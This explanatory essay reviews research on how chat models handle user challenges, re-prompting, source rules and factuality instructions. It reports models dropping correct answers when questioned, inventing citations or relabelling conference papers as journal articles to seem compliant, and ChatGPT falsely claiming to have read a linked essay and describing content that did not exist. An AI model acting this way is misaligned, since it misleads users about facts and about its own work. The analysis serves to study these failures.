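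When challenged, GPT-4o almost never gave up a right answer, but it also kept about 72 percent of its wrong ones and replaced most of the rest with new wrong answers. The DeepSeek model corrected most of its mistakes but also abandoned many of its right answers. A test that challenged only wrong answers would make the DeepSeek model look much better than GPT-4o.

The overall effect depends on how often the first answer was right. If A is the initial accuracy, k is the share of right answers that the model keeps and c is the share of wrong answers that it corrects, its accuracy after the challenge is:

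A′ = A · k + (1 − A) · c

The DeepSeek model was right 95 percent of the time at first. After "Are you sure?" it kept 56.6 percent of its right answers and corrected roughly two-thirds of its wrong ones, so its accuracy fell to about 57 percent. GPT-4o started at 97 percent and stayed close to that. For a model that is right 95 percent of the time, questioning every answer improves accuracy only if the model corrects wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it abandons right ones.

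The figures for wrong answers rest on few cases, since Claude made only about 50 mistakes on the problems that had an answer and GPT-4o about 75. The suggested answer of 36 must also have been absurd for many problems, and a plausible wrong number might have had more effect on the models that changed their answers less often.

Problems with missing information were harder. The models gave the correct reply, that they couldn't answer, in only 18 to 45 percent of cases, and sometimes abandoned it after a follow-up. Phi-4 abandoned 2.5 to 3.6 percent of these correct replies when the user merely asked whether it was sure, but 22.6 percent when the user suggested 36, an answer that the available facts couldn't support.

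Accepting every correction is no better a sign of reliability than ignoring them all. When a user writes "Non-fiction only", the model should comply, because the user decides what kind of text they want. But if a draft correctly dates a flood to May 31 and the user writes "The flood was on May 13", the model should not simply change the date.

A model that accepts every factual correction is only as accurate as its user on the points the user raises. If the user is right about four out of five of them, the fifth correction introduces or preserves an error, even when the model started with the right information. A user who isn't sure of the flood's date would have to look it up, because challenging the model can't settle it. When challenged, the DeepSeek model might well have dropped May 31, and GPT-4o might have kept May 13 if it had written that first.

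## The same request asked again in other words

A user who would rather not argue with a chat model can ask again, which is called re-prompting. Each way of doing this gives the model different text. After the first Johnstown scene, the user could have done any of the following.

| What the user does | What the model reads next | Is the failed answer in the context? |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerates the reply | The same request | No |
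| Edits the first message | A changed request | No |
| Starts a new conversation | A new request and nothing from before | No |
| Sends a follow-up | The request, the scene and a correction | Yes |
| Pastes a reworded request into the same conversation | The request, the scene and a second request | Yes |

Regenerating only draws a new response to the same prompt, so it helps if the first failure was partly bad luck. Editing and restarting let the user change the wording, and they also remove the scene from the conversation. They have the same effect in a conversation this short, but in a long one, editing the tenth message keeps everything before it, which a new conversation would lose.

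Products also differ in what they let users edit. According to *Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026), Gemini lets users edit only the most recent message. ChatGPT and Claude let them edit any earlier message, but start a new branch of the conversation instead of revising the old one.

### Ten versions of one request

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends a widely used test called IFEval to measure how much small changes to a request matter. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with at least one requirement that a program can check, such as a word limit or a data format. One prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep.

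For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write nine close variants, three of each kind:

- A rewording asks for the same post, with the same limit, in a different sentence.
- An added requirement is harmless, such as plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The program still checks only the original requirement.
- A small change to the task might ask for around 450 words instead of at least 400.

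GPT-5-mini then screened the variants for errors. In trials, it caught more than 99 percent of deliberately faulty variants. The result, IFEval++, has 541 tests of ten prompts each.

Its measure, reliable@k, gives a model credit for a test only if it succeeds on all k prompts:

reliable@k = 1 if all k answers pass, and 0 otherwise

The reported score is the average over all the tests. With k = 1, it is the model's accuracy on the original prompts. With k = 10, a model that passes nine of a test's ten prompts scores zero on that test.

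GPT-5 passed 95.9 percent of the original prompts, but it passed all ten versions of a prompt in only 78.4 percent of the tests, a relative drop of 18.3 percent. That was the best result among 46 models. The weakest, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.0 to 22.2 percent. Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding by default, so most of the variation should come from the prompts rather than chance. These results are from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

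### Why failures cluster

Some drop was inevitable, because passing ten prompts is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had a 95.9 percent chance of passing each prompt, independently of the others, it would pass all ten in about 66 percent of the tests (0.959¹⁰). It passed all ten in 78 percent. About 117 of the 541 tests contained at least one failure, compared with about 185 if failures were independent. The failures were concentrated in fewer tests, presumably because some tasks are harder for the model however they are worded.

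This calculation assumes that the variants were as difficult as the originals. If GPT-5 had passed 97.8 percent of the variants, independent failures would also produce a score of 78 percent. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, provides clearer evidence. With an independent 58 percent chance on each prompt, it would pass all ten less than 1 percent of the time, but it did so 22 percent of the time. Independent results would produce that figure only if it passed about 90 percent of the variants, compared with 58 percent of the originals.

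Dong and colleagues also scored each kind of variant separately, counting a test as passed if the model succeeded on the original and all three variants of that kind. The last column shows the score GPT-5 would get if its failures were independent.

| Kind of variant | GPT-5 passed all four (%) | Expected if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 90.4 | 84.6 |
| Added requirement | 86.5 | 84.6 |
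| Changed task | 88.7 | 84.6 |

Rewording caused the least trouble. In 5.5 percent of the tests, GPT-5 passed the original prompt but failed at least one rewording.

Whenever failures cluster, a request that has failed once is more likely than an average request to fail again. Suppose GPT-5 always succeeds on 74 percent of tasks and succeeds 84 percent of the time on the rest. Its average would be 95.8 percent, and it would pass all ten versions in 78.5 percent of the tests, which is almost exactly what happened. But a request that has just failed must belong to the harder group, so the next wording has an 84 percent chance of success, not 96. Many other mixtures would fit the results, and real tasks don't fall into two neat groups.

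The exact wording can matter for no obvious reason. In a preliminary experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with word limits and varied the limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B fail many tests it had passed, although any text that meets the first limit also meets the second. Users can't predict this, but a slight change to a request that failed may be enough to make it work.

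The program that scores IFEval++ checks only the form of an answer, so a model could pass with 450 words of false advice about sleep.

### How people correct chatbots

Each prompt in IFEval++ is a fresh request, whereas most people continue the same conversation after a failed answer. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to classify each message in logs from Bing Chat and WildChat, a public collection of conversations with earlier OpenAI models. On average, 18 percent of users' messages directly corrected a misunderstanding, and another 5 percent restated an earlier request. In a comparison set where a person played the assistant, the figures were 3 and 4 percent. That set had different tasks, so the difference between people and models doesn't fully explain the gap.

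WildChat users with more than one conversation began 10.7 percent of their sessions by correcting or restating a request from the previous 30 minutes.

Corrections also tended to cluster. The probability that a user's message corrected or restated something was 0.12 overall, but 0.30 if their previous message had done so. One correction may have led to another by lengthening a confused conversation. But hard tasks and demanding users would produce the same pattern, just as hard tasks produce clusters of failures in IFEval++.

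Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted WildChat messages differently in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* and arrived at a higher figure. They found that 26.5 percent of users' messages were new attempts at a request with some feedback, which included refinements and clarifications as well as complaints. Another 4.8 percent repeated the same prompt with nothing added. After the fifth turn, new attempts with feedback made up 83 percent of users' messages, partly because users who are happy with the first answer have usually left by then.

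Barry and Hines asked 17 participants how they change an earlier request, and let them choose more than one answer. Sixteen (94.1 percent) said they send a follow-up message, and 12 said they send a modified copy of the old prompt. Six said they edit the earlier message, and four (23.5 percent) said they start a new conversation.

With so few participants, each person accounts for almost 6 percentage points. Even with a random sample this small, the true share of users who restart could be anywhere from about 7 to 50 percent, and this sample wasn't random, because 15 of the participants worked in research or software. But in both the logs and the survey, people mostly corrected a chatbot by adding a message, which leaves the failed answer in the context.

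### Letting users rewrite the conversation

Barry and Hines built a chat program with a mode for editing the conversation history. In one of their tasks, the user asks for Ireland's GDP in 2021, reads some answers, and then realises they meant Iceland. In the ordinary mode, the correction becomes another message, while in the editing mode, Gemini 2.5 rewrites both sides of the conversation as though the user had asked about Iceland from the start.

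The same 17 people tried both modes on three scripted tasks, with ten starting in the ordinary mode and seven in the editing mode. They rated the editing mode better on all five questions, and every difference was statistically significant. The questions covered how clean the conversation was, how clear its current assumptions were, how confident they were that the chatbot would follow those assumptions, how much they wanted to start over, and how easy the correction was. Fifteen of the 17 said they would be likely to use such a feature.

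Some of that preference follows from the study's design, because one question asked whether the conversation was free of outdated information, which the editing mode removes. The statistical tests also treated each person's ratings on the three tasks as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than a sample of 17 people justifies. More importantly, the study measured what users thought of the conversations, not whether later answers were more accurate.

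In one sample conversation for each task, editing cut the average length from 581 tokens to 238. Several participants worried about losing useful material, and some asked for a way to compare versions. Editing could also hide an error in a factual draft. If the Johnstown user asked the model to remove invented people, it might delete Edwin Marsh's name but keep his last-minute warning as an event, and the rewritten conversation would not show where the warning came from.

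### Leaving out the model's earlier replies

A program can also remove earlier replies without rewriting anything. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges, on subjects such as coding, science and creative writing. They generated answers with Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2, giving each model the full history and then four shorter versions of it. GPT-5 compared the answers. One of the researchers checked 80 of its judgements on quality and agreed with 74.

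The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with the shorter history as with the full one. Huang and colleagues counted small losses as equal, so this is a fairly generous standard.

| What the model read before the current message | Quality of the answer | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| All the user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
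| All the user's messages, with the replies left out | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Models could do without most of the history because much of it was irrelevant. About 36 percent of users' later messages could be answered without any earlier text. Models often answered better from summaries than from the full replies, partly because they tended to repeat the full replies. Answers written from summaries were also about a quarter shorter.

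These averages cover every kind of message, so they don't show which method works best for corrections. Keeping only the previous exchange would have kept all of the first Johnstown scene. A one-sentence summary would have shortened it, but a summary such as "The assistant told the story of a telegraph clerk during the flood" would still name the wrong genre and make Marsh seem like a historical figure. Leaving out the assistant's replies would have removed him, but it gave worse answers on average, much as removing replies hurt coding tasks in the replay experiment with "Acknowledged".

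Huang and colleagues then looked for cases in which an earlier reply had damaged a later one. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 104 of 729 answers by GPT-5.2, or 14.3 percent. The most common problem, with 39 cases, was that the model kept to the content or style of its earlier answer although the user had asked for something else, which closely resembles the second Johnstown scene. In another 27 cases, the model repeated a false statement from an earlier reply as though it were true. A new draft can therefore be in the genre the user asked for and still repeat an invention from the old one.

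To test whether long conversations in general caused the problem, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, mostly from Wikipedia, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The problem disappeared in all 96 cases they tested. In one answer, GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text as if it had written it.

That result is less striking than it sounds, because Claude was looking for material carried over from earlier replies, and those replies were gone. Some of the flagged problems might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history. The experiment suggests that length alone doesn't cause this kind of error, but it doesn't show how much better the new answers were.

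### Removing only the mistake

Starting over discards everything the model got right along with its mistake. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes Loci, a method that tries to find the particular misunderstanding and remove only that. In the paper's example, a user asks for a flight "Not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant records the opposite. Every flight it then proposes is wrong, but it can't tell from the user's rejection of a flight which recorded requirement is at fault.

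Loci considers everything the user might want and asks which requirements would have to be wrong in each case. Its score for requirement i is:

cᵢ = Σ b(x) · [1 − ℓᵢ(x)]

The sum is over every possible choice x. Here ℓᵢ(x) is 1 if x fits requirement i as the assistant recorded it and 0 otherwise, and b(x) is the estimated probability that x is what the user wants. The score is therefore the estimated probability that the recorded requirement excludes the choice the user wants.

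In a simple version, b(x) depends on how many requirements a choice breaks. Suppose the assistant has recorded "before 6 p.m.", "non-stop" and "under $300", and each record has a 90 percent chance of being right. The user rejects the only flight that fits all three, leaving four others. Two break only the time requirement, one breaks only the price requirement, and one breaks both the time and non-stop requirements.

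A flight that breaks one requirement gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and the flight that breaks two gets 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. The four weights add up to 0.252. The time requirement scores (0.081 + 0.081 + 0.009) / 0.252, or 68 percent, compared with 32 percent for price and 4 percent for non-stop. The scores add up to more than 100 percent because more than one requirement can be wrong at once.

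Loci then checks the requirement with the highest score. It deletes the requirement if that score is high, asks the user about it if the score is middling, and changes nothing if the score is low.

Morosini and colleagues tested Loci on games of Twenty Questions in which Llama 3.1 8B played both questioner and answerer. After a wrong guess, they counted the further questions, checks and wrong guesses needed to reach the right answer. Loci needed an average of 8.14 of these steps, compared with 20.17 for a simpler method that checked the most recent answers first and 41.84 for starting over.

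Starting over was much less of a disadvantage in a second test, which used requests for services such as hotels. It was the best alternative to Loci, taking 3.17 further exchanges on average compared with Loci's 2.63. These conversations involved a few simple requirements, such as price and area, which the assistant could quickly ask about again.

The large figure for Twenty Questions also overstates how much most people would lose by restarting. The restarted game kept only the fact that the last guess was wrong, so the model had to ask everything again. A person can copy the settled details into the first message of a new conversation, an approach that Laban's results support.

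Llama was poor at finding its own mistakes. When Morosini and colleagues had it rank earlier answers by how likely it was to have misunderstood them, recovery took much longer than with Loci's ranking, which cut the effort of recovery by 41 percent. Asking a chat model where it went wrong may therefore send the user to the wrong part of the conversation.

Loci works only when someone can list everything the user might want and the user doesn't change their mind. That is realistic for flights, but nobody can list every possible account of a flood. The Johnstown user wouldn't need Loci, because the whole request was ten words long and easy to retype in a new conversation. After forty messages of agreed changes to a report, it would make more sense to edit the message that caused the trouble, or to start again with a written list of what had been settled.

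### Trying again with a checker

If a model succeeds 70 percent of the time and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in three tries is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3 percent. But the user still has to work out which drafts are good, because one picked at random has only a 70 percent chance of success.

The tries may not be independent either. Suppose the 70 percent average comes from a model that always succeeds on 60 percent of requests and succeeds 25 percent of the time on the rest. Three tries would produce at least one success for about 83 percent of requests. If the model always succeeded on 70 percent of requests and never on the rest, regenerating would not help.

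A program can check which answers to an IFEval++ prompt meet its requirement. Dong and colleagues generated several answers to each prompt and counted the prompt as passed if at least one did. With only three answers per prompt, the small models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored higher than Llama-3.3-70B, the best open model in the main test, which had passed all ten versions in 71.0 percent of the tests. Llama had one try at each prompt, so this shows the value of retries more than the quality of the small models. The gains levelled off at about 12 answers, probably because the models kept failing some requests however often they tried.

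A model's confidence rating can't replace such a program. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to rate, from 0 to 9, how confident they were of following a prompt. The ratings barely predicted which prompts the models would follow. Given one prompt a model followed and one it didn't, its ratings would put the two in the right order about 55 percent of the time for Qwen3-8B and 52 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

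A program can count 600 words instantly, but usually neither a program nor a reader can tell from the text alone whether Edwin Marsh existed. Retrying can't reliably remove errors that the checker misses, however many times the model tries.

Suppose a user keeps regenerating until a draft looks right, and never rejects a good one. Let p be the share of drafts that are good and f the share of bad drafts that the user accepts by mistake. The chance that the accepted draft is good is:

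p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

If each draft has a 70 percent chance of being good (p = 0.7), a user who catches every bad draft always ends up with a good one. A user who accepts half the bad drafts ends up with a good one 82 percent of the time, and a user who can't tell good drafts from bad does so 70 percent of the time. The number of tries doesn't appear in the formula, so being willing to ask more times doesn't make up for failing to spot bad drafts.

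Retries can raise the share of hidden errors. Suppose half of a model's Johnstown drafts are accurate, 30 percent are obviously fiction, and 20 percent look factual but include an invented witness. A user who regenerates whenever the draft reads like a story will reject all the obvious fiction. Of the remaining drafts, 20 out of 70, or 29 percent, include an invented witness. The model now appears to follow the instruction every time, but the draft the user keeps is more likely to contain a hidden error than the first draft was.

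## A reading list restricted to journal articles

A rule about which sources a model may cite can also produce hidden errors, without any retries. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for famous journal articles on computing topics where most leading work appears at conferences. With more reasoning, both models broke the journals-only rule far less often, but they attached false journal names to more papers and listed more papers that don't exist.

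### The request and the three kinds of error

The prompt called for ten "famous peer-reviewed journal articles" on each of 25 topics, such as federated learning and diffusion models. For each article, the model had to give the authors, year, title, journal, volume, issue number and pages, and rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that the article existed exactly as described. The prompt required every field to be filled in, with no explanation. The models couldn't search, so every detail had to come from their training.

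Niimi ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning off and then at a medium setting. Users can't switch off Gemini's reasoning completely, so Niimi ran that model at its minimal and high settings. Each setting produced 250 records, for 1,000 in all. Twenty undergraduates searched Google Scholar for the titles and recorded what they found, which Niimi then checked.

The records could go wrong in three main ways:

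- An open breach is a real paper that visibly breaks the rule. One model listed the forecasting paper Informer and correctly gave its source as the proceedings of the AAAI conference.
- A relabelled paper is real, but the record disguises it as a journal article. Autoformer, another forecasting paper, appeared at the NeurIPS conference. A model with reasoning placed it in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* and made up an issue and page numbers to match.
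- A fabricated paper doesn't exist. One record describes "Privacy-preserving knowledge distillation: A review and outlook", supposedly in the journal *IEEE Access* in 2020.

### What reasoning changed

The table gives the percentage of records in each group.

| Type of record | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
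| Open breach | 74.8 | 13.2 | 66.0 | 26.0 |
| Relabelled | 4.8 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 12.8 |
| Fabricated | 8.0 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| None of these | 12.4 | 65.2 | 21.2 | 49.2 |

Niimi gives two figures for GPT-5.2's fabrication rate without reasoning, 8.8 percent and 20 of 250 records. The table uses the second, which equals 8.0 percent and fits the 2.8-point increase Niimi reports.

The last row is 100 minus the other three. Most of these records should be real journal articles, though some have a wrong year or page number. With reasoning, this group grew much more than the two kinds of hidden error. GPT-5.2 produced 154 fewer open breaches, 15 more relabelled papers, 7 more fabricated ones and 132 more records with none of these faults. Gemini produced 100 fewer, 15 more, 15 more and 70 more, in the same order. So reasoning mostly replaced conference papers with real journal articles, as the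 user had asked.

The rise in relabelling was statistically significant for both models, but the rise in fabrication was significant only for Gemini. GPT-5.2's increase from 20 to 27 fabricated papers could be due to chance. The tests also treated all 250 records as independent, although the model wrote them ten at a time, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the tests suggest.

Niimi also scored each record for authenticity, whether or not it met the journal rule. An accurate record of a real paper scored 2, a real paper with wrong details scored 1, and a fabricated paper scored 0. Reasoning made both models follow the journal rule more often, but it improved authenticity only for GPT-5.2, whose average score rose from 1.48 to 1.56 as its fully accurate records rose from 140 to 166. Gemini's average fell from 1.57 to 1.37, and its fully accurate records fell from 158 to 123.

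At least 47 of GPT-5.2's 187 open breaches must have contained some other error, because the model produced only 140 fully accurate records of any kind. Niimi's description of the models without reasoning as accurate but disobedient therefore overstates GPT-5.2's accuracy.

### Why the obedient list can be worse

Someone writing a factual draft can see from Informer's record that it is a conference paper, and can then drop it or decide that a conference is good enough. The Autoformer record has no such visible sign of a problem. A quick search may not reveal one either, because the title and authors are right and the paper will turn up. The writer has to compare the listed journal with where the paper was published. A fabricated paper is easier to catch, since a search for its title should find nothing.

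The Johnstown user might face the same problem after asking for an account based only on newspapers from 1889. If the model cites a later history of the flood, the user can see that it broke the rule. But if it attributes a passage from that history to an 1889 newspaper, the user has to find the newspaper to discover the error.

The combined number of relabelled and fabricated papers rose from 32 to 54 in GPT-5.2's lists and from 32 to 62 in Gemini's. A user who pasted a whole list into a draft without checking it would therefore get more hidden errors from the version that followed the instruction.

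However, this doesn't make each apparent journal article less trustworthy. If we assume that all the fabricated papers were presented as journal articles, GPT-5.2 without reasoning listed 63 apparent journal articles, of which 32 (51 percent) were relabelled or fabricated. With reasoning, it listed 217, of which 54 (25 percent) were relabelled or fabricated. For Gemini, the share fell only from 38 to 34 percent. A user who needs journal articles and is willing to look up every one is better off using reasoning, especially with GPT-5.2, because the list that follows the instruction contains many more real articles.

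### How the prompt discouraged an honest answer

For some topics, ten famous journal articles may not exist. The prompt made this hard to say because it required exactly ten, with every field filled in, and forbade explanation. A model could still have returned a shorter list or given doubtful records low confidence ratings. Niimi collected those ratings but didn't analyse them. They matter because users would at least have some warning about a false record if its confidence were 10 rather than 95.

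Niimi acknowledges that the prompt ruled out "I don't know" and recommends giving models a legitimate way to say they can't meet a requirement. The experiment therefore shows what these models do when they have almost no such way, which is a narrower finding than the "fundamental limitation" of reasoning that Niimi describes.

There is evidence that GPT-5.2 will acknowledge that it can't follow an instruction when it is allowed to. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes a task in which models must write without using a particular letter. GPT-5.2 failed 493 times, but in 443 of those cases its response stated that it couldn't meet the requirement and used the forbidden letter in the explanation. The same was true of 28 of Claude Opus 4.7's 146 failures and only 3 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 628. A ban on explanation may therefore have suppressed honest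 answers more often from GPT-5.2 than from some other models.

Niimi also argues that the models distorted facts they had memorised, because models tend to memorise papers as widely cited as Autoformer. But Niimi didn't remove the journal rule and ask the same model where Autoformer had appeared. If it then answered "NeurIPS", the rule probably caused the false journal name. If it still named a journal, the false name would be an ordinary mistake. Niimi didn't examine the models' reasoning either, so the experiment can't show how they arrived at the false names.

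A comparison with easier requests would help. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tests coding models on tasks that have no solution, alongside matched tasks that do. A researcher could try the same reading-list prompt on medical topics, where journals publish most of the leading work. If reasoning increased relabelling there too, a shortage of suitable articles couldn't be the whole explanation.

Allowing a model to explain that it can't find enough articles might not stop it from inventing some. *Refusing the Impossible* has a category called "hedged compliance", in which a model warns that something may not exist and then writes code that uses it anyway. A model could likewise warn that few journal articles exist on a topic and then list ten, some of them fabricated.

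### A publication-year limit

The closest thing to a replication is *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026), which tested a different rule and didn't compare reasoning settings. Zhao, Tang and Qian gave four models 144 research questions and asked for a paragraph with five references on each question. In one condition, the references also had to come from a certain range of years, typically the five years up to 2025. The models couldn't search. A program then looked for each reference in two scholarly databases.

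| Model | References confirmed, no year limit (%) | References confirmed, year limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o | 23.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 6.8 | 1.1 |

At most 2.6 percent of any model's references fell outside the permitted years. A check of the dates alone would therefore have shown nearly perfect compliance, even though the share of references that the program could confirm had fallen sharply. Zhao and colleagues also describe "venue laundering", in which a model attaches the name of a real journal or conference to a title that wasn't published there and may not exist. This resembles the relabelling in Niimi's lists.

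An unconfirmed reference may be real. The program left about half of the references unresolved. Zhao and colleagues checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 were still uncertain.

The year limit also changed the task, because models tend to know less about recent papers. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references without letting them search. Every model fabricated a larger share when asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work, by 12 to 24 percentage points, even though neither request set a strict range of years. Much of the collapse could therefore come from the models' weak knowledge of recent papers. The journal rule may have a similar effect by steering models away from the conference papers they know best.

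Extra requirements don't always reduce accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues asked for eight references organised into categories, with no year limit, the share of Claude Sonnet's references that were confirmed rose from 38.1 to 47.5 percent.

### Permission to be uncertain

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested what happens when the prompt lets a model admit uncertainty. Twelve versions of open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, answered 900 questions on law, science and medicine. A third of the questions had no correct source. One version of the prompt contained only the question. Another told the model to say so if it wasn't certain that a source existed, because uncertainty was better than a wrong citation.

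This permission cut the share of answers with at least one citation from 67.7 to 31.9 percent, and it affected some models much more than others. A model that stops citing may also leave out real sources, so we can't infer from the drop alone how many fabrications the permission prevented.

A third version asked for at least two academic citations. Among models that had gone through instruction tuning or later training, 74 percent of answers to this version contained a fabricated citation, compared with 34 percent for the plain question and about 45 percent for a request for a long answer that didn't mention citations. Part of the difference arises because an answer with more citations has more chances to include a false one. The exact rates are uncertain because another language model judged the citations. Its verdicts, combined with the database checks, were right about 72 percent of the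 time on a sample chosen to include more fabrications.

Naboulsi didn't combine the two instructions, so it is unclear whether permission to be uncertain still works when the user also demands a certain number of sources. That combination would be the most useful addition to Niimi's experiment. A suitable prompt might ask for up to ten journal articles, invite the model to stop early, and ask for any relevant conference papers in a separate list.

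### When the model can search

Search largely prevents fabrication when the user already knows which paper they want. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for full records of 931 real papers, giving them each paper's title and authors. The models used web search for 97 percent of the records.

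The models fabricated only 1.8 percent of the details and left out 10.1 percent. The prompt didn't require every field, and the models omitted about a quarter of the issue numbers. Niimi's instruction to fill in every field did not allow such omissions.

Still, only 50.9 percent of the records had every detail correct. The models got 92.7 percent of the details right for widely cited papers but only 65.0 percent for papers from 2025 and 2026. Some records gave the wrong venue, for example by citing a preprint of a paper that had appeared at a conference. When Rao and Callison-Burch had the models revise their records against entries retrieved from bibliographic databases, the share with every detail correct rose to 78.3 percent.

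This experiment doesn't show whether search would have prevented the relabelling in Niimi's lists, because each request named a real paper and no rule conflicted with the facts about that paper. A user who asks for ten journal articles also needs the model to find suitable papers and to report when there are too few.

### Asking for more factual answers

Instead of restricting the sources, a user might tell the model to be more factual. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking for short biographies and instructing the model to include only information it considered, say, 90 percent certain.

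They measured the result by splitting each biography into separate factual statements and checking them against Wikipedia:

f = supported statements / all statements

A biography meets a target c if its score f, the fraction of its statements that Wikipedia supports, is at least c. Suppose a biography contains 20 statements and Wikipedia supports 15. Its score is 0.75, so it misses a target of 0.8. Removing two of the unsupported statements would raise the score to 15/18, or 0.83, and the biography would pass.

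The test used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an old model with 7 billion parameters, and covered 183 people or other entities. The table shows the percentage of the model's biographies that met each target.

| Method | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about factuality | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Instruction only | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Instruction after special training | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

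The instruction alone didn't help. Scores were slightly lower with it, but the difference amounts to two or three biographies, which is too few to show that it did harm.

For the special training, Gong and colleagues had Mistral write biographies and used GPT-4 to split them into statements. They then asked Mistral whether each statement was true and used the probability it gave to "True" as a confidence score. They removed the least confident statements until the remaining ones met the target, and had GPT-4 turn the rest back into a paragraph. They trained Mistral on 3,302 of these examples, each labelled with its target. This taught the model to associate a number in the prompt with leaving out the statements it was least sure of.

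The trained model did best with the strictest instruction. When told to include only information it was 100 percent confident in, it produced a biography fully supported by Wikipedia 23.6 percent of the time. Any such biography also meets the 80 percent target, but when asked for 80 percent, the model met that target only 18.7 percent of the time. A user who needed 80 percent accuracy would therefore have done better to ask for 100. Even then, about three-quarters of the biographies contained at least one unsupported statement.

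A model can also become more accurate by giving less detail, since one safe sentence may score 100 percent and tell the reader almost nothing. At the same level of accuracy, the trained model generally included somewhat more statements than the untrained model did with the same instruction.

Gong and colleagues write that "frontier models" don't reliably respond to such instructions, but they tested only Mistral. A current model might do better, particularly if it can search. Still, the small model's failure shows that an instruction to be factual differs from a request for non-fiction, which a model can satisfy through the way it presents the text. To become more accurate without looking anything up, a model has to leave out its false statements, which requires some indication of which ones are false.

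## Invented passages in help with a writer's essays

A writer who asks a chat model about her own essays can tell at once which of the model's statements about them are false. In *Diabolus Ex Machina*, Guinzburg (2025) published unedited screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose several of her essays to link to in a query letter, which writers send to interest literary agents. She compared the outcome to an episode of Black Mirror, a television series about technology going wrong.

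A blogger who reposted Guinzburg's introduction summarised the screenshots. Guinzburg began to wonder whether ChatGPT was reading the essays at all, because it quoted lines she hadn't written and appeared to open links that didn't work. Marcus wrote in *LLMs*, a June 2025 essay on how little control people have over language models, that ChatGPT probably hadn't read the pages it claimed to have read.

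### A link that ChatGPT could not read

Another writer soon tried the same thing and described each step in *When The Oracle Lies*, from the newsletter Are You Experienced. After reading a piece that was almost certainly Guinzburg's, the writer sent ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, a link to an essay called "Overdrawn At The Memory Bank" and asked for an analysis.

ChatGPT replied that it had pulled the article from Substack, the site that hosts the newsletter. It then described an essay about a 1984 television film of the same name, listed the essay's strengths, suggested improvements and added a link for watching the film. The film exists, but the writer's essay doesn't mention it. The reply had source labels for Wikipedia and YouTube. If those labels came from a web search, ChatGPT had found real pages about the film and used them to describe an essay it hadn't read.

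The writer said this was completely wrong and asked whether ChatGPT had read the piece or guessed from the title. ChatGPT apologised for relying on the title and said it had now read the real essay. Its new summary covered emotional repression among Generation X men, a feeling of being "emotionally overdrawn" and the loss of the writer's brother, though the writer has never had one.

Finally, the writer pasted in the whole essay and asked where the previous answer had come from. The part of the reply the writer quotes doesn't answer the question, but it describes the real essay, which is about how hollow it can feel to create an app instantly with AI. The writer found that summary flattering but acceptable.

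| What ChatGPT had of the essay | What it wrote about its own reading | What it described |
|---|---|---|
| A link and the title | It had pulled the article | An essay about a film |
| The link, the title and a complaint | It had now read the real piece | An essay about a dead brother |
| The full text | Its assessment was accurate and grounded | The real essay |

ChatGPT's tone was equally confident every time, so it didn't help distinguish the real summary from the invented ones. The summary became accurate once the text was in the context.

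The writer blames the link, which led to an intermediate page that hid the article. If that's right, ChatGPT had little more than a title and a request for an analysis. The honest reply would have been that it couldn't open the page. But a request to analyse an essay makes an analysis a very likely continuation, and the title was enough to suggest a subject.

ChatGPT dropped the film from its next reply in response to the complaint. But the complaint only ruled out what the essay was not about, without giving its actual subject, and a summary about grief satisfied it while still fitting the words "overdrawn" and "memory". Anyone except the writer would have had trouble rejecting that summary, because newsletters often carry personal essays about grief and few readers know whether a writer had a brother.

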